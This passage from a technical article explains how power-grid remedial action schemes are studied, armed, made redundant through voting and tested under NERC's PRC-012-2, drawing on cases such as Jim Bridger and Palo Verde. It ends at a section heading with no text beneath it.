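Load growth can also put a scheme in the wrong class, even if nobody modifies the scheme. Suppose a scheme sheds a district that draws 220 MW at approval, and demand there grows by 5% a year. Demand is about 281 MW at the five-year evaluation, passes 300 MW in the seventh year, and reaches about 358 MW by the next evaluation in the tenth. Under a 300 MW limit, the scheme would spend about three years in the wrong class. A large new customer could cause the same change at once, and the examples in Levitt and colleagues' presentation use a single load of 1,000 MW. NERC says planners can evaluate a scheme early if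 the grid changes materially, but the standard requires only the five-year evaluation.

A scheme that loses its limited impact status must meet the single-component tests. It may then need a second controller or channel, and adding one requires new approval. Until the work is done, operators may have to restrict how they run the grid.

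## Studies that set when a scheme arms and how much it trips

Reviewers who approve or classify a scheme rely mainly on simulations that planners ran while designing it. WECC expects these studies to determine the arming conditions, contingencies and time limit that go into the owner's dossier, as well as the minimum and maximum the scheme may trip for each contingency and the harm its own action could do.

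The upper limit on tripping matters as much as the lower one. Disconnecting too many customers can push voltage too high. Tripping too much generation lowers frequency across the whole interconnection and can set off underfrequency load shedding far away. WECC therefore says a western scheme should never trip more generation than the largest loss planners allow for on the western grid, unless it disconnects customers to match. The frequency problem appears five to ten seconds after the event, so planners have to run these simulations longer than a normal stability study.

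### Power-flow and stability studies

For overloads, planners use a power-flow study, which calculates the steady flow on every line from the demand at each substation, the output of each generator and the electrical properties of the network. They remove a line from the model, solve the model again and compare the new flow on each remaining line with that line's rating. If a flow exceeds the rating, they remove generation in steps until the overload disappears. The total removed is the minimum the scheme must trip. The method compares two steady states and does not model the seconds between them.

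Loss of synchronism happens in those seconds. *PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS* (Miller, Schloss and colleagues, 2009) describes this at a Wyoming coal plant with four 530 MW units, which sends most of its power west over three long 345-kilovolt lines. A short circuit near the plant pulls the voltage down, so the generators can't deliver their power. The turbines keep driving them, and they speed up until relays disconnect the faulty line. The generators then swing against the rest of the grid, with one fewer line to carry their power. If the plant's output is low enough, the swings die away; otherwise the plant loses synchronism.

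A time-domain simulation reproduces this by calculating the speed and angle of every generator in small time steps. Planners repeat the simulation at different output levels to find the highest one the grid can survive. At Jim Bridger, WECC also did not allow voltage to fall more than 30% below its earlier value on the first swing.

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2021), in *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation*, report a new study of the same plant. With the scheme switched off, they simulated a severe fault that took out one of the plant's 345-kilovolt lines. Relays had six cycles to clear the fault when the plant was below half output, but only four when it was above 90%. When two lines were lost, the grid could not meet WECC's requirements without the scheme. With the scheme on, it stayed stable if the coal units tripped within five cycles of the fault and the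 wind farms within eight.

The wind farms are electrically farther away, so tripping them helps less per megawatt. In the simulations, tripping 627 MW of wind had about the same effect on voltage as tripping 497 MW at the plant, a ratio of 1.26. The study adopted 1.3, so the scheme has to trip 130 MW of wind where 100 MW of coal generation would be enough.

Studying voltage collapse also requires a simulation over time, and the result depends heavily on how the model represents customers' equipment. *Local and Wide-Area Network Protection Systems Improve Power System Reliability* (Guzmán, Tziouvaras and colleagues, 2004) describes a fault in West Tennessee that lasted more than a second and pulled nearby voltages below 75% of normal. In hot weather, motors began to stall. Stalled motors draw more reactive power, which sustains magnetic fields but does no useful work, and this kept the voltage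 low for over ten seconds. The area lost more than 700 MW of load. A model that treated demand as a fixed number of megawatts would not have reproduced the stalling.

All these results depend on the accuracy of the grid model. In August 1996, power swings on the lines between Oregon and California grew until the western grid broke apart. Guzmán and colleagues report that the planners' model did not predict this, and that engineers had to change it extensively before it matched the recordings. An arming level calculated with the earlier model could have looked safe when it was not.

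### A worked example with five generating units

In this example with invented figures, a plant has five 300 MW units and exports up to 1,500 MW over two lines, which are the only path. Each line can carry 900 MW for a short time. Losses are ignored.

As with the two-line plant described earlier, the scheme needs to arm when export exceeds what one line can carry, here 900 MW. Above that level, the amount to trip is

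amount to trip = export − 900 MW.

At full output, the required amount is 600 MW, or exactly two units. The scheme can only trip whole units, so at other output levels it often has to trip more than the formula requires.

| Units running | Export (MW) | Must trip (MW) | Units tripped | Export afterwards (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at 180 MW | 900 | 0 | None | 900 |
| 5 at 200 MW | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
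| 4 at 300 MW | 1,200 | 300 | 1 | 900 |
| 5 at 240 MW | 1,200 | 300 | 2 | 720 |
| 5 at 300 MW | 1,500 | 600 | 2 | 900 |

An export of 1,200 MW appears twice, with different trip amounts. A table based on export alone would trip too little in one case or too much in the other, so the logic must also read each unit's output. Several rows also leave the surviving line at exactly 900 MW. Operators must then reduce output further before the short-time rating expires, and a meter that reads slightly low could leave the line overloaded. A real design would arm below 900 MW and trip somewhat more than the minimum, partly to allow for a breaker that fails to open.

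Now suppose a line far from the plant is out for repair. The plant's own two lines are unaffected, but its connection to the rest of the grid is weaker. A new stability study shows that after losing one of its lines, the plant can stay in step only up to 700 MW. At full output the scheme must now trip at least 800 MW, which takes three units. The old table would trip two and leave 900 MW, and the plant would fall out of step. Between 700 and 900 MW, the old table would not arm the scheme. A power-flow study might show no problem, because 900 MW is within the surviving line's rating.

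### From study cases to arming tables

Planners can't study every hour of the year, and the hardest case isn't always the busiest hour, so they choose cases that should cover the year's extremes. They typically start with models of different seasons and load levels, raise the flow on the path being studied to its limit, and vary which generators are running and which lines are out of service.

*Wide Area Special Protection Scheme on the Salt River Project System* (Adamiak, Sykes and Brunello, 2006) describes a scheme for the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. The plant had three reactors of 1,287 MW each, and the western grid could withstand the loss of any two. The owners then raised the plant's output, starting with 120 MW at one unit. A study found that losing two units could now overload lines between California and Oregon and pull frequency slightly below 59.75 hertz. The remedy was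 to shed 120 MW of demand around Phoenix.

This scheme arms when the combined output of any two reactors exceeds 2,550 MW, slightly below the 2,574 MW that two originally produced. Shedding load was hardest in the early morning, when demand was lowest. Designers selected 14 substations that together always had at least 150 MW of load to shed. The controller arms substations one after another until it has 150 MW available, and disarms some if the total rises above 250 MW. The 150 MW includes a 30 MW margin for failed components, missing load and rounding, since the equipment could measure power only to about 1% of full scale.

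Thresholds may also depend on the direction of flow. AESO's *Major WECC Remedial Action Schemes (RAS) Used in Standard PRC-004-WECC-AB1-1* (2026), a list posted by Alberta's grid operator but last revised in 2007, includes a scheme for the loss of a line between Malin and Hilltop. If more than 150 MW was flowing north, the scheme connects a reactor, a device that lowers voltage. If more than 235 MW was flowing south, it also trips another line.

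At Jim Bridger, a controller calculates the thresholds continuously. Miller and colleagues give the amount to trip as

G = K × (F − A) − X,

where F is the plant's output or the flow on its lines, A is the arming level for the contingency, and X is the generation the scheme has already tripped in the past five seconds. K is a correction for the type of fault and existing outages, and usually equals one. With F at 1,500 MW, A at 900 MW and X at zero, this gives the same 600 MW as the five-unit example. Subtracting X prevents the scheme from tripping too much if a second line opens moments after the first.

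The arming level comes from a second formula, which combines measured power flows with coefficients from planning studies. Each season has its own set of coefficients, and the controller selects different values when it detects that a line or another important element is out. It recalculates up to 64 arming levels every 200 milliseconds. Changing the coefficients accounts for the distant outage in the worked example if the scheme monitors that line and planners studied its loss.

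More monitoring also reduces unnecessary trips. Planners have to assume the worst about anything a scheme doesn't measure, and Miller and colleagues report that earlier, simpler versions tripped units needlessly for this reason. Having a scheme is of considerable economic value because the plant would otherwise have to reduce its output from more than 2,200 MW to 1,300 MW.

But these controllers apply old stability results to current measurements rather than running new studies, and the number of results needed grows very quickly. *Idaho Power RAS* (Vaughn, Schloss and colleagues, 2010) describes a neighbouring scheme that covers 64 contingencies and up to 64 existing outages. Each outage is either present or absent, so there are 2^64 possible combinations, about 18 billion billion. Most could never occur in practice, and the designers provided space for 1,000. Even so, the main tables have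 room for more than 57 million coefficients. Planners can hardly have simulated each one separately, so many values must rest on judgement about which cases are similar.

Engineers can also make errors when they turn study results into logic. For the Jim Bridger upgrade, planners specified the correct action for a series of test cases, and engineers ran 130 old and new cases through a replica of the controller. Shah and colleagues report that some of the programmed actions had to be changed.

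### The time budget

The stability study also sets a deadline, which designers divide among the parts of the scheme. For the most severe fault at Jim Bridger, the limit is five cycles, or 83 milliseconds, from the start of the fault until the generator is disconnected. Miller and colleagues give this breakdown:

| Step | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Line relays detect the fault | 16 |
| Communication, for a fault close to the plant | 0 |
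| Controller processes the signal and closes the trip contact | 20 |
| Generator breaker opens | 25 |
| Total | 61 |
| Limit from the stability study | 83 |

The margin is about 22 milliseconds. The relays and the breaker take two-thirds of the total, so a faster computer could save only a little time.

The controller is fast because it chooses which units to trip before a fault occurs. It updates its lookup table of units to trip each time it recalculates the arming levels. When a line opens, it acts on the latest table and freezes its calculated values for five seconds, because measurements taken during power swings could lead to a poor decision.

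A fault on one phase of a line allows more time to act, and it can spread to the other phases before relays clear it. If the scheme acted at once, it might trip one small unit for the first fault and then need to trip more, so the designers added a delay.

The Salt River scheme has one second to act. Adamiak, Sykes and Brunello measured how long messages took to travel from Palo Verde to four substations and back, which was 14 milliseconds on one network and 11 to 46 milliseconds on the other. They did not time the breakers, but the scheme opens these in sequence over one second, so the breaker sequence takes far more of the available time than communication does.

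### When schemes interfere with each other

An adverse interaction occurs when a scheme's settings or action cause another scheme, relay or control to act wrongly, or when several actions that are safe separately cause harm together. The 2011 blackout in the south-western United States involved such an interaction.

Schemes that share equipment can provide less relief than the grid needs. Suppose two schemes each rely on tripping the same 300 MW generator. If one contingency triggers both, the grid needs 600 MW of relief but gets only 300 MW. WECC warns planners to check for this overlap. In AESO's list, the Libby and Noxon hydroelectric plants and Jim Bridger each appear in schemes for two different transmission paths.

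The owners of the Jim Bridger and Idaho Power schemes dealt with the overlap by designing them together. Idaho Power's scheme can signal Jim Bridger's to trip either 350 or 700 MW, according to Shah and colleagues. The 2009 design limited tripping to two units in any 30 minutes. This coordination works when the owners already know that their schemes affect each other.

Finding unknown interactions is harder. The 279 western schemes counted in 2017 form 38,781 pairs and about 3.6 million groups of three. Testing each pair against 100 contingencies, ten generation patterns and four seasons would take 155 million simulations. Testing the groups of three would take about 14 billion, even if every scheme works perfectly and the order in which they act doesn't matter.

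Most schemes are too far apart to affect each other, so planners can discard most of these combinations. A large computer could simulate many of the rest, but this would first require an accurate model of every scheme, and the databases that coordinators keep are not required to contain the necessary settings. Engineers therefore use their knowledge of the grid to choose which combinations to study, and they are most likely to leave out interactions they don't expect.

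### Automating the design

In *Optimal Design and Cascading Failure Evaluation of Remedial Action Schemes*, Rangarajan and Roald (2023) use an optimisation program to choose what a scheme should trip. The program represents the grid before a contingency, just after it, and after the scheme has acted. It minimises the total cost of normal generation and remedial action, with a penalty of $5,000 for each megawatt of customer load shed and $1,000 for each generator tripped.

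They tested it on a standard 24-node model with 2,850 MW of demand, after cutting line ratings to 80% to create congestion. The scheme monitored one line that six outages could overload. The program selected a single 155 MW generator to trip. A second program then simulated cascading by removing a line, applying the scheme, tripping the most overloaded line that remained, and repeating.

| How the grid was run | Generation cost | Outages that led to cascading, of nine tested |
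|---|---|---|
| Ignoring contingencies | $61,001 | 9 |
| With the optimised scheme | $62,784 | 0 |
| Secure against every contingency without a scheme | $68,197 | 0 |

The scheme cut the cost of secure operation by about 8%. However, it did not always prevent cascading when Rangarajan and Roald moved demand around the grid while keeping the total at 2,850 MW. When they varied demand at each node by up to 10%, 68 of 100 random patterns allowed a workable starting point, and three of those led to cascading after at least one outage. With variations of up to 50%, 55 patterns were workable, and the most severe line outage led to cascading in 27 of them. In 16 of those 27, tripping the chosen generator did not relieve the monitored line, and in the other 11 the overload was on lines the scheme didn't monitor.

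These rates don't apply to real grids because the model is small, the designers used only one load pattern, and the simplified power-flow method can't represent voltage collapse or loss of synchronism. The experiment does show how a scheme can fail with no change in total demand, so an arming rule based on total demand would give no warning.

Rangarajan and Roald suggest either designing for many load patterns or recalculating the action as conditions change. The first approach would fit existing reviews because it still produces a fixed list of conditions and responses. With the second, reviewers could not check every action in advance, so they would have to judge whether the program that selects the actions can be trusted.

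## Unwanted operation and the failure of a single component

Every scheme above limited impact must pass two tests, in which planners assume that one part of the scheme is faulty and work out what happens to the grid. Both tests are on the reviewer's checklist before approval and in the Planning Coordinator's evaluation every five years, as Parts 4.1.4 and 4.1.5 of PRC-012-2.

Part 4.1.4 covers unwanted operation, in which a component malfunctions and the scheme acts although no contingency has occurred. The grid must stay stable and within its equipment ratings and voltage limits, without cascading. The part sets no separate limit on lost demand. NERC reasons that a scheme may disconnect customers only where the planning standard already allows it for the contingency in question, so the demand lost unnecessarily in an unwanted operation should stay within the same allowance.

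Part 4.1.5 covers failure to act. If one of the scheme's components fails when a contingency requires the scheme to operate, the grid must still perform as well as the planning standard requires for that contingency. In NERC's example, a plant becomes unstable after a three-phase fault unless a scheme trips one of its units. A scheme that depends on a single relay does not pass, because the plant would become unstable if that relay failed.

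NERC's examples of components are relays, measuring devices, communication channels, battery supplies, logic processors and the control circuits up to a breaker's trip coil. The reviewing Reliability Coordinator makes the final decision on what else counts as a component.

### Ways to pass

Henneberg and Erwin suggest speaking of a scheme's "immunity to single component failure" rather than its redundancy, because duplicating equipment is only one way to achieve that immunity.

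The most direct way to guard against the failure of a single component is to build two separate schemes, each able to do the whole job. WECC wants the duplication to cover detection, arming, alarms, power supplies, communications, controllers and trip circuits, so that technicians can take one scheme out of service while the other provides full cover. Utilities still let the two schemes share a few parts. Both may draw on one station battery through separate fuses, take readings from separate windings of one voltage sensor, and use the same microwave tower.

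The owner can also arm more generation or load than the grid needs to lose, so that the remedy is still large enough if part of it fails. Another option is an automatic backup, such as opening the breaker on the high-voltage side of a transformer when the one on the low-voltage side fails to open. NERC also accepts manual backup if operators can complete it within the time that equipment ratings allow. Manual backup might suit a line that can carry an overload for half an hour, but it would be too slow for a plant about to lose synchronism with the grid.

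Ordinary breaker failure protection is often too slow to serve as the backup, because it allows time for the first breaker to open before opening others around it. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025), which simulates faults on a test grid, assumes that this takes 200 milliseconds. For the most severe fault at Jim Bridger, the generator must be disconnected from the grid within 83 milliseconds.

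None of these methods prevents a scheme from acting without cause, and a second controller or extra armed generation can make the consequences worse. Voting addresses this by letting the scheme trip only if enough of its controllers agree. If no single malfunction can trigger the scheme, it passes Part 4.1.4 by design. Otherwise, planners must show that the grid can tolerate the unwanted operation.

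### One failed trip at the five-unit plant

When the five-unit plant in the earlier example is at full output, the scheme must remove two units, or 600 MW, to bring exports down to the 900 MW that the surviving line can carry. If the scheme arms only two units and one breaker fails to open, the plant still exports 1,200 MW, which is 300 MW over the line's limit.

Arming three units allows for one failing to trip. If all three trip, the plant exports 600 MW, and if one fails, it exports 900 MW, which the line can carry. WECC recommends the same margin in general terms, advising that a scheme trip extra generation equal to the largest unit that might fail to disconnect.

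The planner must then check the opposite error, in which a faulty controller trips all three armed units while both lines are in service, and the grid loses 900 MW without cause. The plant's two remaining units easily stay in step with the grid because they export little power over two good lines. But generators in other areas make up the loss, and their extra output must not overload the lines it flows through. The planner must also check local voltage, which the three units helped to support. The effect on frequency depends on the size of the grid. The western grid, which can withstand the loss of two Palo Verde reactors, could absorb a loss of 900 MW. On a small grid planned around the loss of one 500 MW unit, frequency might fall far enough to set off underfrequency load shedding.

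If the loss is too large, the owner could go back to arming two units, which would limit the unwanted loss to 600 MW, and duplicate the trip circuits and breakers for each. It could instead keep three armed and use voting, so that no single controller can trip them all. A fault in one unit's own trip circuit would then disconnect only that unit.

Arming an extra unit protects only against a failure in the last step, such as a stuck breaker. If the plant has one controller and that controller fails, none of the three units trips, so the owner still needs a second controller. The extra unit also trips unnecessarily in nearly every genuine event, because the equipment usually works properly. An unwanted operation also removes more generation when the scheme has to trip more units. When the distant line in the earlier example was out for repair, the scheme had to trip three units, so it would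 have to arm four to allow for a stuck breaker. An unwanted operation would then remove 1,200 MW from the grid.

Changes on the grid can also remove the margin even if the scheme itself stays the same. Suppose a scheme must shed 200 MW of demand and arms three districts of 100 MW each. If any one district fails to disconnect, the other two are still enough. If a factory closes and demand in one district falls to 60 MW, a failure to disconnect either of the others means the scheme sheds only 160 MW. If demand in all three districts grows to 130 MW, an unwanted operation disconnects 390 MW rather than 300 MW. NERC cites both kinds of change as reasons for evaluating schemes every five years.

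### The arithmetic of voting

The process industries use similar logic to shut down chemical plants and have a compact notation for voting. *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), a note from the consultancy Kenexis, lists the common arrangements. "2oo3" means that two out of three channels must call for a trip, where a channel is one complete path from measurement to command.

If each channel independently has a probability p of failing when needed, one-out-of-two logic fails only if both channels fail, with probability p². Two-out-of-two logic fails if either channel fails, with probability 2p − p². Two-out-of-three logic fails if at least two channels fail, with probability 3p² − 2p³. If p is instead the probability that a channel signals a trip when it shouldn't, the same formulas give the chance of an unwanted trip, with those for one-out-of-two and two-out-of-two swapped.

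The table uses an illustrative value of 0.01 for both errors, as in the earlier comparison of one, two and three controllers, and adds an arrangement with two voting sets. The first column is the chance of failure each time the grid needs the scheme, and the second is the chance of an unwanted trip over a fixed period.

| Logic | Fails when needed | Trips without cause |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
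| One-out-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.000298 | 0.000298 |
| Two separate two-out-of-three sets, either of which can trip | 0.00000009 | 0.000596 |

The false-trip figures are somewhat pessimistic if false signals are brief, because two of them would have to overlap in time.

The same arithmetic applies to arming extra units. If each unit has a 0.01 chance of failing to trip, a scheme that arms two units and needs both will trip too few with probability 0.0199. Arming three when two are enough lowers this probability to 0.000298.

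Voting loses much of its benefit while a fault remains unrepaired. According to *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a textbook on industrial shutdown systems, if one of the three channels is stuck on "trip", the logic becomes one-out-of-two, because either of the others can complete the vote; if it can no longer signal a trip, the logic becomes two-out-of-two, because the other two must agree. With the figures above, a channel stuck on "trip" raises the chance of an unwanted operation from 0.000298 to 0.0199, a factor of about 67.

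Maintenance has a similar effect on duplicated schemes. If one half of a one-out-of-two scheme is out of service for a total of 1% of the year, the average chance of missing an event doubles, from 0.0001 to about 0.0002. WECC reports that some utilities carry on as normal with one half out, while others soon switch in a third, standby system or lower the grid's operating limits. It accepts both policies.

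The voter can also fail. Lyons and Vanderkulk examined the effect of imperfect voting circuits in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, an early analysis of two-out-of-three voting in computers. A single voter that failed once in a thousand attempts would raise the 0.000298 in the table to about 0.0013, so the voter would cause most of the failures.

### Two sets of three controllers

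The lines from the Jim Bridger plant run for 240 miles over high, rugged ground, and Miller and colleagues report an average of 0.8 faults a week on them, or about 42 a year. Most require no tripping, but on any of them the scheme could miss a necessary trip or make an unwanted one. A missed trip could destabilise the grid, while an unwanted trip shuts down a 530 MW coal unit, which is costly and makes the unit less reliable afterwards. If each fault carried a 1% chance of an unwanted trip, the plant would have one about every two and a half years. At the probability of 0.000596 in the last row of the table, it would have one about every 40 years.

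The scheme has the arrangement in that last row, with two sets of three controllers and separate batteries for each set. Two controllers in a set must agree before that set can trip a unit, and either set can act alone. Each controller runs its own vote on data shared by all three, so the set does not depend on a single voter. Two controllers in each set would have to fail to stop the scheme from reaching a decision, which is why Miller and colleagues say that disabling it takes "four very specific device failures".

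That count applies only to the controllers. Because of cost and complexity, the designers did not triple the communication links from distant substations or the units that assess fault severity, so each set has only one of each. Two failures, one on each communication network, could therefore prevent both sets from detecting that a distant line had opened.

Having two sets also created a new way to trip too much generation. The sets read power from different meters, whose readings never match exactly. When a generator's output is close to a threshold, one set may select Unit 1 and the other Unit 2 for the same event, and the plant then loses both. Tests showed that the sets disagreed "quite often". The designers added a pair of supervisors that compare the two plans in advance and, when the plans differ, allow only the set with healthier equipment to act. Sending a plan to a supervisor and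 receiving its decision takes about 12 milliseconds. A second line might open within that time, so the logic waits 16 milliseconds after the first trip before handling another event.

WECC asks for less than this in ordinary duplicated schemes. When two controllers differ, the system should at least raise a mismatch alarm, and the operator should have standing instructions on what to do.

### Faults that identical copies share

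All the figures so far assume that channels fail independently, but identical channels often do not. According to lecture notes from Florida State University, if two of three modules fail in the same way, the majority is wrong. The voter then rejects the one correct answer.

The results change if even a small share of failures disable every channel at once. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. The next table sets it at 5% or 10% and keeps the total chance of a channel failing at about 0.01. These percentages are again illustrative.

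| Share of failures common to all channels | One-out-of-two | Two-out-of-three | Two sets of two-out-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.00000009 |
| 5% | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |

With no shared failures, the six-controller arrangement is over a thousand times more dependable than one-out-of-two. When 5% of failures are shared, that advantage almost disappears, because a single shared cause can disable all six controllers, just as it can disable two. At that level, an owner would gain more by finding and removing shared causes than by buying another controller.

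Incorrect settings are an obvious shared cause of failure in duplicated schemes. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (2021), which is about the protective relays used in many schemes, notes that digital relays test themselves, but that the self-test cannot check whether the settings are valid and misses some faults in the input and output circuits. Maintenance is needed to find what the self-test misses, but there is evidence that maintenance becomes the main source of hidden failures, because a technician may forget to restore the original settings. If the same technician services both halves of a duplicated scheme from the same faulty instructions, both halves will be wrong.

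A software error can also affect every controller at once. Miller and colleagues note that each controller at Jim Bridger uses an identical code library to choose between sources of data, so the choices will be identical. This is useful when the code is right, but an error in the library would produce six identical wrong choices and no disagreement for the supervisors to detect. A wrong coefficient in the arming tables, or an error in the grid model from which planners derived it, would likewise affect all the controllers without causing them to disagree.

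Redundant controllers can share input data as well. *Implementing a Dual Triple Modular Redundant Country-Wide Special Protection System* (Lewis, Day and Rodriguez, 2016) describes schemes in Taiwan that also use two sets of three controllers. The three controllers in a set receive the same input data but make separate decisions. They vote on binary signals such as breaker positions, and they average measurements such as power flow after discarding any outside the allowed range. If all the values are out of range, the logic suspends itself. This design catches a controller that misreads its input, but not a signal that was wrong before it reached all three.

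Many utilities used to buy the copies from different manufacturers, but *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* gives two reasons to doubt this remedy. Relays of different makes often contain parts from the same suppliers, and the aviation industry has built highly reliable systems from identical redundant components. Two identical systems at Jim Bridger also disagreed often enough to need supervisors, and controllers with different hardware and software would probably disagree more.

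Adding a different kind of check may be a better use of diversity than adding a different make of the same controller. Jim Bridger's primary and backup supervisors use different hardware, software and communication protocols, although the two main sets are alike. At Taiwan's Datan power station, a relay measures the generators' output and lets a trip command through only if that output has just fallen faster than a set rate, as it should when the lines open. If a software error made all six controllers order a trip when no lines had opened, output would be steady and the relay would block the command. The relay makes the scheme somewhat less dependable, because too high a setting could also block a genuine trip.

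Poor design can defeat voting even when only one device fails. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that shut down when one of its three voting safety controllers failed, although two-out-of-three logic should tolerate a single failure.

### Schemes for extreme events

Part 4.1.5 does not require redundancy in a scheme for an extreme event, because the planning standard sets no performance requirements for such events. Owners have no obligation to install these schemes, so requiring redundancy might discourage them from installing any.

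Part 4.1.4 still applies, because an unwanted operation would happen under ordinary conditions, when the grid is supposed to be secure. Because there are no requirements for the original event, NERC uses those common to all contingencies in the planning standard. Henneberg and Erwin therefore suggest two-out-of-three voting for these schemes, rather than redundancy alone.

On the illustrative figures, two-out-of-two logic would have a slightly lower probability of an unwanted trip than two-out-of-three logic (0.0001 against 0.000298) and would need one fewer controller. But it would fail to operate in about one extreme event in fifty. A third controller reduces that to about one in 3,400, which seems worth the money for a scheme whose only purpose is to prevent a disaster.

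### Published risk assessments

Very little published work measures how often real schemes fail. Most studies assume a failure rate or leave out hardware failure. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* assumes a 0.1 chance that a line's primary protection fails to clear a fault, and notes a "large gap" in the literature on estimating the probability of such contingencies. The 0.1 figure is ten times the one in the tables above and describes line protection rather than remedial action schemes.

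*Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?* (2016) examines a gap in conventional N-1 planning, which treats any corrective action planned for after a contingency as fully reliable. In the study's small test network, the corrective action is a change in generators' output. One contingency leaves two branches intact, and both become overloaded if that action fails. Rangarajan and Roald point out that changing generators' output is usually neither automatic nor fast enough to count as a remedial action scheme. The study's probabilities therefore don't apply to such schemes, but N-1 planning also leaves out the possibility that a scheme will fail.

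Rangarajan and Roald's cascading simulations, described earlier, also leave out component failures. Their program carries out the programmed trip whenever the monitored line overloads. A broken relay or lost channel would add to the cascades they found.

Operating records under PRC-012-2 are unlikely to fill the gap. Henneberg and Erwin explain that if one half of a duplicated scheme fails and the other half handles the event properly, the standard does not count the failure as an incorrect operation. The owner may well repair the fault and keep a record, but need not report it as a deficiency in the scheme's operation. Yet engineers could use these events to estimate how often channels fail, and how often two fail together.

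### Whether one component is the right limit

The limit to a single component failure follows the logic of N-1. A scheme acts after the grid has lost something, so a failed component is a second fault. Requiring the grid to withstand two failed components would mean planning for a third fault, and every extra layer adds equipment to maintain and more ways to trip by mistake.

The test in Part 4.1.5 counts failures but does not account for their probability. A duplicated scheme whose channels each fail one time in ten would pass, yet it would miss one event in a hundred even if the failures were independent. A scheme with a single channel that fails one time in a thousand would not pass, although it would be ten times more dependable.

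A limit based on probability would avoid this, but it would require trustworthy failure rates, which owners mostly lack. Owners could also reach almost any target by choosing a convenient beta factor. A reviewer can apply the single-component test using drawings and a parts list, which is a good reason to keep it.

The test also depends on which failures engineers consider credible. For communication circuits, WECC regards radios, switches and batteries as credible sources of failure, but not towers or antennas that the owner maintains. It also accepts a shared station battery for the scheme itself if an alarm reports any failure. An alarm helps only if operators have time to reduce flows before the next contingency. WECC notes that separate batteries are becoming more common, especially at higher voltages.

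A more serious weakness is that PRC-012-2 requires the grid to withstand inadvertent operation of a scheme only when it results from the malfunction of a single component. The previous version of the standard, PRC-012-1, covered inadvertent operation from any cause. NERC narrowed the rule so that owners could satisfy it with voting and similar safeguards, which is sensible for random hardware faults.

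The narrower rule does not cover causes of unwanted operation that bypass the vote. A controller that correctly executes faulty logic has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, and the standard does not specify whether one programming error copied into six controllers counts as one failure or six. A scheme could therefore pass even if its full unwanted operation would cause a widespread blackout, as long as no single device could trigger that operation. The reviewer's checklist requires the effects of an unwanted operation to be identified, but they need not be tolerable once voting has ruled out a single malfunction as the cause.

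A modest addition would be to simulate the complete unwanted action for every such scheme, whether or not it uses voting, and give the reviewer the result. The five-unit plant would need one more set of simulations, with 900 MW missing and both lines in service. The scheme would not have to pass this test. If the grid survived, a shared software error would be expensive but tolerable. If it did not, the reviewer would know that the grid's safety depended on the controllers not all acting wrongly at once, and could ask for an independent check like the one at Datan.

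## Functional and end-to-end testing

Engineers test an installed scheme by giving it known inputs and recording what it does. The test checks whether the controller in the substation has the right settings, whether it receives the signal that a distant line is out, and whether its output goes to the right breaker. A study can't establish these things, even if it shows that tripping two generators within 83 milliseconds keeps a power plant synchronized with the grid. NERC expects the test to confirm that the scheme detects the state of the grid, chooses the correct action and takes it in the expected time, using the settings and logic that are in service.

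*Wide Area Special Protection Scheme on the Salt River Project System* reports that in early trials of the Salt River Project's load-shedding scheme in Arizona, routers on several of the intended paths blocked the scheme's messages, which carried no address that a router could use. A power-flow or stability study would have missed this because a grid model contains no routers. The engineers built the final network without routers in the path.

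The tester compares the scheme's output with its logic table. If planners derived that table from a faulty grid model, the scheme can therefore pass the test by taking the wrong action within the required time.

### Components, segments and the whole chain

NERC's maintenance standard for protection equipment, PRC-005, covers the parts that a remedial action scheme shares with ordinary protection, such as relays and batteries. For example, the owner verifies that a relay measures current and voltage properly. PRC-005 does not cover the programmable controllers that run the decision logic in many schemes. Requirement R8 of PRC-012-2 calls for a functional test that covers these controllers and checks that the parts work together.

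The owner can test the scheme in segments. In NERC's example, a line relay sends a power measurement to a programmable controller. The tester checks that the measurement arrives, that the controller processes it correctly and that the controller's outputs are appropriate. If the controller must also send a command back to the relay, the tester checks that path too. The tester does not need to check the relay's accuracy again, because PRC-005 already covers it.

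An end-to-end test checks the whole scheme at once, from detection to the tripping command. NERC also accepts testing in segments because many schemes cannot be tested in one piece. Segment tests are easier to schedule, especially when several companies own parts of a scheme. But two segments can each pass while the connection between them is faulty, so it is safer for neighbouring segments to overlap at a shared device.

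NERC refers owners to an IEEE guide on testing protection, C37.233 (2009). The guide recommends a coordinated plan that covers inputs, outputs, communication, logic and throughput time, which is the time from an input changing to the output responding. Testers should compare that time with the system modelling for different contingencies. According to the guide, the test coordinator should also know the purpose of the scheme, where technicians isolate it, which scenarios they will simulate and how to return it to normal operation.

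### Acceptance tests before first service

Approval under PRC-012-2 is based on documents, but owners and suppliers usually test a scheme before it first enters service. In a factory acceptance test, the supplier connects the finished controllers to simulated signals and the customer checks the responses before delivery. A site acceptance test repeats some of these checks after installation, using the real wiring and communication channels.

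Miller and colleagues describe the testing of Jim Bridger's two sets of controllers. Engineers first tested the software, hardware and communications separately. They then tested the assembled system, pushing it beyond its specified limits, before the factory acceptance test. They repeated the process several times as they found and fixed problems. At the substation, they installed the new scheme alongside the old one, which stayed in operation, and worked through a checklist of every input and output. For a final site test, they connected a simulator to both sets of controllers.

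The later upgrade to include wind farms was harder to test because the scheme was already protecting the grid. Shah and colleagues report that engineers upgraded one set of controllers while the other stayed in service. The engineers ran the upgraded set in monitoring mode for a short time to check its calculations and decisions before allowing it to act, then did the same with the second set. The work took four weeks. Both sets were out of service only briefly, while engineers upgraded the operators' display.

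Monitoring mode shows how a controller handles real measurements, but few disturbances occur during the monitoring period. At the average fault rate given earlier for Jim Bridger's lines, the full four weeks would include only about three faults, and most would require no tripping. Most of the evidence about tripping decisions therefore had to come from the simulated cases.

### What R8 requires

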